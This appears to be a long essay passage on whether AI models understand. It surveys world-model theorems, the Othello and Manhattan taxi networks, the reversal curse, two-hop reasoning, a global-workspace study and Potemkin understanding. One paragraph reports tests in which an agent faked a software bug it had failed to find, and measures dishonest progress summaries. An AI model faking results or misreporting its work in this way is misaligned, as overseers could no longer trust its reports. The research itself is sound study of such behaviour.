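Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. To judge their risks without practising there first, she has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause their symptoms. A medical AI that could do the same must have learned this too. Richens and Everitt conclude that robust control requires "understanding", by which they mean learning a causal model.

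### What a general agent must have learned

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a similar theorem about agents that can achieve new goals in a familiar environment. Here a *world model* is an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the environment to another.

The assumptions are that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent can see which state it is in. The agent is also assumed to be able to get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states to stay the same over time. Its goals are sequences of sub-goals, or choices between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs in order or find an engineer and report the fault.

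The number of sub-goals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth, *n*. For every goal up to that depth, the agent must succeed at least 1 − *δ* times as often as the best possible agent. We can then recover the true probability *P* of any transition from the agent's choices, and our estimate *P̂* satisfies

$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If *P* is 0.2, the agent is perfect (*δ* = 0) and the goal depth *n* is 51, our estimate will be off by at most 0.08. If the agent can handle goals of depth 801, the maximum error falls to 0.02. If it has a failure rate of 36 per cent at depth 51, the maximum error is 0.1.

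The proof uses goals that force the agent to choose between two incompatible alternatives. For example, suppose a robot must try 50 times to open a jammed valve that opens on one attempt in five. Before it starts, it can press a left-hand button, and succeed if the valve opens at most *k* times, or a right-hand button, and succeed if the valve opens more than *k* times. A good robot presses the right-hand button when *k* is small and switches to the left when *k* reaches 10. From that switch we can estimate the valve's probability of opening as 10 out of 50, or one in five. More attempts would make the estimate more precise, which is why we can recover more accurate models from agents that can handle longer goals.

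Richens and colleagues show that an agent doesn't need a world model if it only has to achieve the right next state. Such an agent can perform perfectly even if its behavior reveals nothing about the transition probabilities.

They also tested a simplified version of their procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to partly hidden environments and shows that somewhat less general agents also contain enough information to recover a model.

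The two kinds of competence require different amounts of causal knowledge. Suppose humidity and mould always rise together in a greenhouse. An agent could plan for any goal without representing which causes the other. It would need to know the direction of causation if someone began treating the mould directly, the kind of change Richens and Everitt's agent has to handle.

### Is a recoverable model a model the agent uses?

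The theorems assume the agent is competent and show that we can recover a model from its choices. To show that a model is enough for understanding, we would need to argue in the other direction, from the model to understanding.

Being able to recover a model from an agent's policy also doesn't show that the agent uses the model. We can work out a town's latitude from a year's list of its sunrise times, but someone who consults the list to decide when to get up isn't using the latitude. Similarly, Block's look-up machine could list the right action for every goal and every history. We could recover an accurate world model from that list, but our procedure would be doing the calculation. Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan, and that the theorem supports no deeper claims about what the agent knows.

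One could reply that no real agent could store such a list, since even ten possible sub-goals give ten billion sequences of ten. An agent with limited memory needs a shorter way to produce its choices, and an obvious one is to store the probabilities and calculate from them. This is a good reason to expect capable agents to use world models. But it depends on facts about memory and training that are not part of the theorem, so we have to look inside the agents to check whether they do.

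Richens and colleagues point out that an agent might learn a world model and still perform badly because it makes planning mistakes. A probe might detect the model even though the agent's choices don't reveal it.

Richens and Everitt prove that the best decision after any of the changes they consider can be worked out from an accurate causal model. But their result is about what follows from the model, and an agent that has the model may be unable to work that out. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, yet a beginner who has learned them perfectly will still lose most games. She has an accurate model of how the pieces move, but she can't work out enough from it to understand the position in front of her.

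### Models inside trained networks

The best-known early evidence that networks do use such models comes from the board game Othello. In 2022, Li and colleagues trained a language-model architecture, since nicknamed Othello-GPT, to predict legal next moves from sequences of earlier moves. Richens and Everitt report that the network's activations represented the state of the board. When Li and colleagues changed this representation, the predicted moves changed to suit the new board, even for positions unlike those in training. The network was therefore using a representation of the board to choose moves, rather than just continuing familiar sequences.

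The quality of such a model depends on the training data. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) retested two of the Othello networks, one trained on championship games and the other on artificial games. Both networks looked equally good on the usual tests. But the championship network usually failed to treat two openings alike when they led to the same board, and it broke down immediately when the researchers forced it to play unusual moves. The network trained on artificial games played almost perfectly under the same conditions.

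The preeclampsia experiment by Lindsey and colleagues is the closest equivalent in a commercial language model. A model that was repeating familiar medical phrases might go directly from the words in the prompt to the question about visual disturbances, whereas a doctor would first think of the diagnosis and then ask the question because of it.

To find out which route Claude 3.5 Haiku took, the researchers trained a *transcoder*, a second network that approximates the model's computation using units that are easier to interpret. They then calculated how much each unit contributed to later ones and kept the most important links. These links ran through the diagnosis of preeclampsia and also led to the model's second choice, protein in the urine. Features for the rival diagnosis, diseases of the gallbladder and bile ducts, were active too. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia feature,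 the model's question changed to fit the rival diagnosis.

So the model accurately represented part of the disease's structure and used that representation to reach an answer. But the experiment covers one type of answer to one prompt, and Queloz and Beckmann think it justifies trust only in similar cases. It doesn't show whether the same connections would affect the model's choice of drug, or whether the model would send the patient to ward 6.

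Accurate predictions do not guarantee an accurate internal model. In *What has a foundation model found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict the orbits of planets, and it did so well. They then tested its *inductive bias*, the assumptions it brings to a new task when it has little new data. Newton's laws explain the orbits, so a network that had learned those laws should need little new data to learn to predict the force on a planet. The network consistently failed to apply Newtonian mechanics to tasks like this. The researchers concluded that it behaved as if it had learned rules of thumb for its original task.

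This is good evidence that the network could not use Newtonian mechanics for other purposes, which is already a reason to deny that it understood the physics. It is weaker evidence about what the network represented, because a network can perform badly despite having a good model. This seems to have happened with a network trained on taxi rides in New York.

### The Manhattan taxi network

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict a taxi's next turn from its starting point, its destination and its turns so far. They did not give the networks a map. The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. One network learned from the shortest routes between pairs of intersections, another from nearly shortest routes, and a third from 91 million random walks through the city.

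All three predicted a legal turn almost every time, but this proves less than it seems to. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program with no information about the board that chooses columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

They therefore designed harder tests. Two routes that end at the same intersection, with the same destination, should allow the same onward journeys. The random-walk network scored only 0.50 out of 1 on this *compression* test, and the other networks scored 0.10 or less. In another test, the researchers forced detours by replacing three-quarters of the random-walk network's turns with the legal turns it rated least likely. Only 51 per cent of its routes were then valid.

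Finally, they drew the map that the network's routes implied. It contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. To check whether random errors alone could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, which produced a map much closer to the real one. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the true street map.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the random-walk network. They computed a direction for each intersection by averaging the network's activations there and subtracting the overall average. Using these directions, they could identify the taxi's location with at least 90 per cent accuracy at 99.6 per cent of intersections. To check for streets, they activated one intersection, gave the network a turn, and recorded which intersection's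 activation grew most. The correct intersection ranked first for 76.6 per cent of streets and in the top five for 93.3 per cent. Another method recovered the correct next intersection 89.2 per cent of the time.

They also showed that the network uses the map. In their "teleportation" test, they edited the activations to move the taxi's represented position to a different intersection next to its destination. On 200 test cases, the network chose the right turn from the *new* position 93 per cent of the time. It chose that turn in 8 per cent of cases when the researchers used random intersections, and never without the edit.

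The errors came mostly from the process that locates the taxi on the map. The network keeps a running estimate of the taxi's position, and it represents thousands of intersections as directions in a fairly small part of its activation space. When the signal for the true position is weak and noise is high, the network can activate the direction for the wrong intersection and choose a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. This happens mainly on long rides while the taxi is still far from its destination, a situation that was very rare in training. In the test behind the strange map, the start and destination were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training.

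Such mistakes are often harmless because the network represents intersections with the same legal turns similarly. If it confuses two of them, the next turn is probably still legal, and its record of recent positions can help it recover. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) treated a tendency to group states by their legal moves as a weakness. In the taxi network, this tendency exists alongside an accurate map and limits the damage from errors.

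To test their explanation, Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position after every move. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69, and success on detours from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent. This supports the explanation, although the improvement on detours is modest and more than a quarter of them still failed. They also examined 94 pairs of routes that had failed the compression test. In every pair, the network had correctly represented both routes as ending at the same intersection, and the errors came later.

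The two teams disagree less than they appear to. Vafa and colleagues define recovering a map by behaviour, so a network must generate all and only the legal routes. The random-walk network fails by that definition, whatever is inside it. Dr Benchmark might say the same of LOOK-UP or EQUATION. Beckmann and colleagues refute the further inference that a network with incoherent routes must have an incoherent map, but their finding applies only to networks trained on random walks, as this table of their results shows (all figures are percentages).

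| Training routes | Intersections reliably identified | Streets recovered | Rides with no illegal turn | Success on detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 12.7 | 23.5 | 71.7 | 0.0 |
| Nearly shortest | 17.1 | 12.2 | 74.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walks, large network | 99.6 | 89.2 | 91.5 | 63.1 |
| Random walks, small network | 99.7 | 81.9 | 96.7 | 77.5 |

The original verdict still looks right for the first two networks. They could find shortest routes, but their maps were poor and they almost never handled detours.

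### What the network needs besides the map

The random-walk network has an accurate map and uses it, but it still sends the taxi down streets that don't exist. It has the starting point and every turn since, so it could find the taxi's position by following those turns on its map, but on long rides it sometimes fails to apply what it has learned. Someone who thinks an accurate model is enough could say that the network understands Manhattan's streets and merely gets lost, as an experienced driver might in thick fog. The comparison fails because fog hides information the driver needs, whereas the network already has the information it needs.

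Knowing where the taxi is isn't enough to get it to its destination either. The network also has what Beckmann and colleagues call a *goal compass*, which represents the direction of the destination and favours turns towards it. When they removed the compass, the taxi still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations. The networks trained on shortest and nearly shortest routes had a compass too, despite their poor maps. So an accurate map and the ability to head for a destination can each exist without the other.

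Queloz and Beckmann now include these further requirements in their definition of understanding. By this definition, a model understands what it is doing in a given case if it correctly applies circuitry that reliably tracks the domain's structure, and that circuitry controls the output. The circuitry can fail to control the output if it stays inactive, if the model misapplies it, as in the taxi network, or if other mechanisms outweigh it. They distinguish the *depth* of a model's understanding, which depends on how accurate and general the circuitry is, from its *hold*, which depends on how reliably the model uses it. By this standard, the taxi network understands the streets fairly deeply, but its hold is weak on long rides.

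Freeborn's definition can also accommodate the case, because it requires reliable prediction in addition to a model. He could say that the network understands the streets on short rides and less well on long ones. But then an accurate model isn't enough by itself on his account.

Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, go further and question whether reasoning should require a world model at all. They define reasoning as a search in which each step, and the decision to stop, depend on what the search has found so far. They argue that requiring a world model for simulating and planning, as some researchers do, confuses the information a system has with the computation it performs. Mathematics, logic and many puzzles have explicit rules, so a system can reason about them without learning how the physical world works. They also class the sudden switch from memorising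 to accurate addition as "comprehension", a simpler ability than reasoning, while Beckmann and Queloz put it in their highest tier.

The objection is right about reasoning, but it doesn't show that an agent can understand a domain without information about its structure. A program that solves a Sudoku from written instructions may have learned nothing about Sudoku beforehand, but the instructions specify how the cells constrain one another. Without that information, the program couldn't identify the solution however long it searched.

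The distinction between information and computation is a stronger reason to doubt that an accurate model is enough, because two systems can have nearly the same information and use it differently. The large and small networks trained on random walks are roughly such a pair. Their maps are about equally accurate, but the large network makes an illegal turn on 8.5 per cent of the test rides and the small one on 3.3 per cent.

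## Does what a system has learned become available to its inferences?

The taxi networks learned about one subject and used what they learned for one task. A language model learns about bridges, diseases and film stars from a vast number of separate documents. People then ask it questions that can't be answered from any single document, so it has to combine facts it learned separately. Stich thought that beliefs combine freely in this way, unlike subdoxastic states. Researchers can measure how often language models combine facts like this.

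### Weights and context

A fact in a model's answer can come from the model's weights, where training stored it, or from the *context window*. The context window is the text the model is currently processing, including the prompt and whatever the model has written so far.

Facts in the context are much easier for a model to combine than facts it learned in training. While the model processes a word, a mechanism called *attention* lets it draw on its activations for every earlier word. If the prompt contains "Plato taught Aristotle", the model can use that sentence to answer a question about either man. If the sentence was only in the training data, the model has no activations for it to draw on. Training on it made the model more likely to produce "Aristotle" after "Plato taught", which may not help with a question that starts from Aristotle.

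Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, use this example to set out how they expect a model that has trained on the sentence to perform:

| Question | Sentence is in the context | Sentence was only in training |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | Right | Right |
| Who taught Aristotle? | Right | Usually wrong |

The three right answers show that the model has stored the fact and can infer the reverse of a fact of this kind. That is all it needs for the fourth answer, which it still gets wrong.

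### The reversal curse

Berglund and colleagues described this failure in 2023 and called it the *reversal curse*. For example, a model that has learned that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer often can't say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) retells the case and adds that the curse appeared in models regardless of size.

The reversal curse concerns relations with a proper inverse, such as *mother of* and *child of*. People often summarise it as learning "A is B" without learning "B is A", but *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that this can mislead, because swapping the terms doesn't always give a valid inference. For example, a model that learns that a cat is an animal should not conclude that an animal is a cat.

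Models easily reverse facts that are in the context. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) tested in a controlled study whether they fail to reverse facts learned in training because they don't understand inverse relations, and attributed the failure to word order instead. A language model learns by predicting the next token, so a sentence that names Cruise before his mother trains it to get from the son to the mother but not back. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this under certain assumptions about the model. One block of the weights leads from the first term to the second, and another leads back. Training on the forward facts alone leaves the second block at zero, so when asked the reverse question, the model doesn't prefer the right answer to any of the wrong ones.

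Changing the training can remove the failure. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared ordinary training with two methods that hide words anywhere in a sentence and train the model to restore them. The researchers showed the models many facts in both orders, as evidence that the relations were reversible, and tested them on other facts whose reverse they had held back. In the simplest dataset, the models saw 39,800 of 40,000 possible sentences and had to supply the missing 200. Models with ordinary training got almost none right, while the two hidden-word methods scored 100 and 99.5 per cent. On facts about invented celebrities, these methods scored 86.4 and 45 per cent. But when the researchers never hid the first term, so that the models had no practice at recovering it from the second, every score fell to zero.

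Coda-Forno and colleagues then checked whether the successful models used one representation of a fact for both directions. They compared the activations for retrieving a fact forwards and backwards, and found them far apart. They also trained a probe to classify whether a step led from a fact to its reverse or to some other fact. For one method, the probe couldn't distinguish reversals from steps to unrelated facts, and for the other it mostly confused them with steps to facts about the same subject. They conclude that the models probably store each direction as a separate entry.

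This evidence is indirect, the models were small, and the probe would have missed a link that was systematic but not linear. If the conclusion is right, though, the fix gives the model a second fact without connecting it to the first, so correcting one later may leave the other unchanged.

### Two facts learned apart

Other questions require a model to combine two facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 pairs of facts, so no model could have learned the answers from real text. One pair was that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The researchers then asked questions that combined both facts, such as which city Russ's spouse was born in. For 450 pairs, the training data included the combined question and its answer, to teach the models to combine facts. For the other 243, it included only the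 separate facts, each in 30 wordings.

The researchers trained GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two smaller open models. All four learned the separate facts. They did well on new questions combining those facts when they could write out the intermediate step, but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. In the two open models, where the researchers could also measure the probability of an answer, the right answer was about as probable as an answer to a different question.

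The failure does not seem to come from the network storing the facts in the wrong order. The network processes a prompt layer by layer, so it has to look up Russ's marriage in an earlier layer than Hay's birthplace. If facts settled in layers at random, about half the pairs would be in the right order, and the models should have scored about 50 per cent. The researchers also forced the right order in one model, by training the marriages into its early layers and the birthplaces into later ones, and it still failed. Training the model's activations to represent Hay at the right moment did not help either. The model learned to do this for the practice questions but not for new ones.

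Balesni and colleagues suspect that the problem is the form in which the model represents Hay. The model learned to produce the name when given Russ, and to produce a birthplace when given the name. The internal state that leads it to output "Hay" may not work for retrieving Hay's birthplace. Writing the name down solves this, because the model then reads it as input.

However, one of the open models, Llama 3 8B, sometimes answered correctly without written steps when both facts were in the prompt, mixed with facts about ten other couples. It also had some success when both facts had appeared in the same training document. This second result is weaker evidence that the model combined the facts, because a model can learn from such a document to go directly from Russ to Showing.

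The clearest success combined an invented fact with a real one. For instance, the researchers taught the model that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. The model could know from its original training that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model recalled over 99 per cent of the invented facts and answered about 65 per cent of the questions about the real ones. It answered about 20 per cent of the combined questions without writing out intermediate steps, so it joined the two facts in roughly a third of the cases where it knew both. Balesni and colleagues could not explain why one real fact makes so much difference.

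### What should follow from a new fact?

*Knowledge editing* means changing a fact in a trained model's weights. The earlier preeclampsia test put the new fact about ward 6 in the prompt, which made the test easier. Suppose an engineer instead trains that fact into the weights. The model may now say correctly where patients with preeclampsia go. But to place a woman from her symptoms alone, it has to combine the new fact with an old one, and to say which patients belong in ward 6, it has to reverse the new fact. An engineer who checks only the first question could believe the edit had worked when the model still couldn't infer most of what follows from it.

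The facts about Nadia and her colleagues are additions of this kind, and the model inferred their consequences about one time in five when it could not write out its steps. Replacing an old fact is probably harder than adding a new one. If the model learned some of the old fact's consequences separately, as it seems to learn reversals, it will retain them after the edit.

*Believe It or Not* (2025) examines how deeply language models believe facts that researchers have implanted. It tests whether a model applies the fact to related questions, whether it maintains the fact when challenged, and whether it represents the fact as it represents ordinary knowledge. The first test comes closest to measuring integration. The second is weaker evidence of it, because a model might defend its claim about ward 6 against every objection and still send the patients elsewhere.

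Models sometimes draw on facts from other documents without help. Lampinen and colleagues cite experiments by Berglund and colleagues and by Meinke and Evans in which models seem to have answered a question using facts stated elsewhere in their training data. In another experiment, by Cook and colleagues, models that had seen a function's code during training could work out the function's results. Success rates in these studies were usually low, but the successes are enough to refute the claim that a model can only repeat a fact in the form in which it learned it.

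### Learning what is not yet useful

In experiments from the 1920s onwards, psychologists let rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explore a maze containing food and water. The rats ignored both. When they came back hungry or thirsty, they hurried to whichever they needed. Edward Tolman called this *latent learning*, because the rats had learned something they had no use for at the time.

Lampinen and colleagues argue that AI systems mostly fail to make what they have learned available to their inferences. On their view, a system learns what its current task requires and later uses that information only if the new task cues it. The reversal curse would then be one instance of this more general failure.

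One test of this idea used invented codes, each of which replaced 40 symbols with others. A model trained on full definitions of the codes and practised writing messages in them. For some codes, certain symbols appeared in the definition but never in the practice messages. The model could recite the whole definition and could encode those symbols when given the definition, but it scored close to zero when it had to encode them from memory. What the model had learned was available for reciting but not for encoding, much as the moisture reading in the display-only greenhouse appeared on the screen but did not control the watering.

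The researchers then gave the model an *episodic memory*, a store of documents from its training. For each question, the system copied a relevant document into the context along with some irrelevant ones. The model then encoded the unpractised symbols very well, and retrieval also largely solved a test of reversals. The documents contained the same information the model had trained on, but it could now use that information in the context.

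Retrieval had less effect in a maze modelled on the experiments with rats. The agent practised finding 15 of the 20 objects in each maze and often passed the other five on the way. When the researchers asked it to find one of those five, it did better with access to past episodes than without, but still far worse than on the practised objects.

Two features of the design limit what these results show. The researchers chose the relevant document for the model, so it never had to work out which of its memories were relevant. Agents that search their own records do face that problem, which is part of the topic of external memory. The model also had to learn how to use what it retrieved. When the researchers removed training documents in which one part helped to predict another, the model's scores with retrieval fell to about 12 per cent on reversals and 6 per cent on codes.

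A model can correctly answer a question it hasn't practised without combining facts it has learned. For example, if it never read that eagles have wings, it can guess that they do because eagles resemble other birds. In a test built from facts about categories, models without retrieval did fairly well when such associations were available, and worse when the researchers reduced them.

### A workspace inside the model

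All these experiments infer integration from a model's answers. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported finding states inside the company's models that many different processes can use. They took the idea from *global workspace theory*, which says that many specialised processes in the human brain work separately, and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a workspace they can all read. The researchers took no position on whether the models have experiences.

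They looked for states that a model could put into words. For each layer *ℓ*, they calculated how a small change in the activations there would affect the activations in the final layer, both at the same word and at later ones:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here *h* is the activations, *t* and *t′* are positions in the text, and 𝔼 is an average over positions and a thousand texts. *J* gives one direction for each word in the model's vocabulary, which on average makes the model more likely to say that word now or later. Averaging picks out what the model is generally ready to say, rather than what it happens to say in one text. In the middle layers, around 25 of these directions are typically active at once, and they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations.

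The researchers tested whether the model uses these states by swapping one for another. In one test, the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The direction for "spider" became active, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the direction for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Swaps like this changed the answer as predicted in 70 per cent of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

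These 2025 models therefore connect two facts without writing anything down, and Sonnet 4.5 answered nearly all of the fifty test questions correctly. This doesn't show that they could do the same with Russ and Hay, because many documents mention webs, spiders and eight legs together, while nobody had written about Russ.

The most direct test of availability used the same swap in several questions. The researchers replaced the model's internal direction for "France" with the one for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the answer for China each time. An engineer wants a knowledge edit to carry over to related questions in this way. The result also suggests that the model uses one representation of France in many thoughts about France, as we would hope given Evans's generality constraint. But across 192 trials with countries, months, animals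 and numbers, the swap succeeded only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. It failed mostly where the original concept's direction had been weak, and it worked badly for numbers. Perhaps the model handles small numbers outside the workspace, or perhaps the method finds the wrong directions for them.

Another experiment separated two uses of the same information. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its workspace. When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it could still continue the passage in good Spanish and detect an inserted French sentence. So the model's inferences about authors and currencies depend on the workspace, but information about the language guides its writing without depending on it. This closely resembles Stich's contrast between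 a speaker's stored grammar and her beliefs about it.

The researchers also removed the ten most active directions at each word, except any that stood for words the model was about to say. When they did this across enough layers, Sonnet 4.5 got almost none of the two-step questions right. It still classified the sentiment of a text, found answers in a passage and did multiple-choice tests about as well as before.

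### Is an available concept an integrated fact?

The workspace does more than the forty screens we imagined adding to the greenhouse, because the processes that read "France" do different things with it and their results affect the answer. But the workspace makes concepts available, and integration also requires facts. If the directions for "tomatoes", "peppers", "wet" and "dry" are all active, we can't tell from them which plants are wet. Gurnee and colleagues accept that their method treats the workspace as an unstructured collection, and think the model may organise its contents in a way the method misses.

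The researchers also don't know what makes a concept enter the workspace, though the task clearly has an effect. In one experiment, the model had to continue a text with lines of a fixed width, and no numbers appeared among the active directions. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the answer. The model had been tracking the width all along, but the count became available for other purposes only when a question required it. A fact in the weights may never enter the workspace if no question brings it up.

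The researchers work for the company that makes the models, but they had outside critics. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) report in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that their questions were part of the reason the team was still revising its paper in May and June.

### Do written steps remove the failure?

Many current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which is enough in the case of Russ and Hay. Once the model writes that Russ is married to Hay, Hay's name is in the context and the second fact follows easily.

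Writing out the steps works around the missing connection without creating it. Balesni and colleagues trained their models on hundreds of worked examples with the steps written out, and the models still couldn't answer new questions without writing out the steps. Similarly, when Gurnee and colleagues removed the contents of Sonnet 4.5's workspace, the model still did fairly well on school mathematics problems if it could write out its working, but much worse if it had to answer directly. They suggest that the model was writing down what it would otherwise have had to hold in the workspace.

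Whether the workaround is good enough depends on what we count as the agent. Someone who can only do long division on paper can still divide. Gurnee and colleagues think it may be reasonable to treat writing and rereading as part of the model's computation. On that view, a model that writes down the steps has integrated the two facts, and the fact about Hay is available to the whole system, though more slowly than if the model could combine the facts internally.

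However, writing helps only if the model recalls the right fact to write down. In the Russ example, each step leads to the next, but the question about Mary Lee Pfeiffer doesn't mention Tom Cruise, and the model needs his name to recall the useful fact. It might eventually find the answer by going through a list of actors and recalling each one's mother, but it would first have to infer that the answer was likely to be an actor.

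Training can sometimes reduce the need for a prompt, because what a model learns to say in answer to one kind of question can affect what it does when nobody asks. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write about its ethical principles when someone interrupted a task to ask about them. They then tested it on 27 long tasks in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had faked one. The model only had to summarise its progress, and nobody interrupted to ask about its principles. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. Another language model graded the summaries, and the researchers don't know how widely the method would work.

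Inferential integration varies in how much prompting a system needs to use a fact and in how many other facts it can combine that fact with. Suppose a hospital treats preeclampsia in ward 6. One model might send a woman there only after writing down that she probably has the condition. Another might also suggest more beds for the ward after reading that cases are rising, without being asked about wards.

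## Why can a system state a rule and fail to follow it?

Language models can use a fact much more easily once they have written it down, but they sometimes write down the right rule and then don't follow it. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When researchers asked it to complete an ABAB poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". They then asked whether the two words rhyme, and it correctly said they don't.

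GPT-4o may have only learned to talk about rhyme schemes without understanding them at all, or it may have some understanding that affects its explanations and judgements more than its poems. To decide, we need to know how common such failures are and what causes them.

### Potemkin understanding

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) uses the rhyme example to question whether exams written for people can test understanding in models. An exam can include only a few of the possible questions about a concept, but it works for people because they misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku, so one question can expose it.

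In their formal version, an *interpretation* of a concept is a function *f* that classes each relevant piece of text as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is *f\**, and *F_h* is the set of interpretations that people can have. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions, *S*, that a person can get entirely right only by having the correct interpretation:

$$f \in F_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \ \text{ for all } x \in S \;\Rightarrow\; f = f^*$$

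A model has *Potemkin understanding* if it answers every keystone question correctly but has the wrong interpretation of the concept. The name refers to the fake villages that, according to legend, the Russian minister Grigory Potemkin built to impress Catherine the Great. If models can misunderstand a concept in ways that people never do, a model's correct answers to keystone questions meant for people may not show that it understands the concept.

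To measure how often this happens, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined them correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. The researchers treated a correct definition as apparent evidence of understanding, then asked the models to use the same concepts. The models were wrong a little over a quarter of the time when they had to judge whether something was an example of a concept. (The paper reports 55 per cent because it doubles the error rate so that random guessing scores 100.) They failed 40 per cent of the time when they had to produce an example that met certain conditions, and equally often when they had to edit something so that it did or didn't count as an example.

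A model might state a rule and fail to follow it because it consistently misunderstands a concept, or because it treats the concept differently on different occasions. To find out which, the researchers had each model write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked the same model, in a separate conversation, whether the text was an example. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, while o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, scored 0.03.

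They also had models write and answer new questions related to ones they had already answered correctly, then mark their own answers. In one case, Claude correctly worked out that two people were third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, but then marked this answer wrong. Across nine models, the marks were wrong or inconsistent about 31 per cent of the time. The researchers call this a lower bound on misunderstanding. When an answer and its mark conflict, at least one must be mistaken, but the test will miss some mistakes that a model makes in both.

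These results show that a good definition is weak evidence that a model can use a concept. They give less support to the claim that the failures are inhuman. Mancoridis and colleagues relied on examples to argue that people who understood the concepts would not make these mistakes, and did not compare the models' error rates with people's. The argument is convincing for rhymes but less convincing for psychological biases, where a model had to agree with experts about whether Reddit posts showed a bias. People who can define the bias might also disagree with the experts.

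The two automatic tests also don't agree well. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were by far the least consistent about their own examples, yet they had two of the three lowest error rates when marking their own answers. This may be because the tests used different questions, but it suggests that at least one of them doesn't measure how coherent a model's concepts are.

The seven models in the main experiment are now old, but *PotARCin* (2026) found a similar failure in five models using a stricter test. Each puzzle had a hidden rule that turned one grid into another, and the model had to write a program that carried out the rule instead of defining it in words. The researchers could therefore check the program by running it on the puzzle's examples, then compare it with the model's other answers. Even when the program was correct, the models frequently contradicted it when they judged new grids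 or made up their own. Differing opinions about what counts as a good example cannot explain this result.

### The knowing-doing gap

Similar failures occur when a model has to choose an action. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemma2 models on a *bandit problem*, where an agent repeatedly chooses which of several buttons to press. Each button gives a different average reward, and the agent has to find the one that gives the most. If it always presses the best button it has found so far, it may never discover a better one.

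A standard algorithm called UCB (for "upper confidence bound") deals with this by giving a bonus to buttons the agent knows little about. In one common version, it presses the button *a* with the highest value of

$$\bar r_a + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_a}}$$

Here *r̄ₐ* is the button's average reward so far, *nₐ* is how many times the agent has pressed it, and *t* is the total number of presses. Suppose that in 20 presses, the agent has pressed green 15 times for an average reward of 0.5 and red 5 times for an average of 0.3. Green's value is about 1.13 and red's is about 1.39, so the agent should press red. A button it has never pressed gets an infinite value, so the agent should try any such button first.

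The researchers told the largest model, Gemma2 27B, to write out this algorithm, calculate the values and act on them. It identified the right button in 87 per cent of its written calculations. Even then, it pressed that button only 21 per cent of the time. It usually pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried, at a rate the paper gives as 58 per cent in one place and 64 per cent in another. Researchers call this failure to act on a correct calculation the *knowing-doing gap*.

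Gemma failed even though it had already written down the right answer, unlike the models in the last section, which couldn't combine facts without writing them down.

Difficulty acting randomly could explain why a model fails to follow some rules, but it can't explain Gemma's mistakes. UCB always chooses the button with the highest value, so following it requires no randomness unless there is a tie. The difficulty could matter in a game such as rock, paper, scissors, where a good strategy requires choosing each action with a certain probability. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a model may know the right probabilities without being able to act on them.

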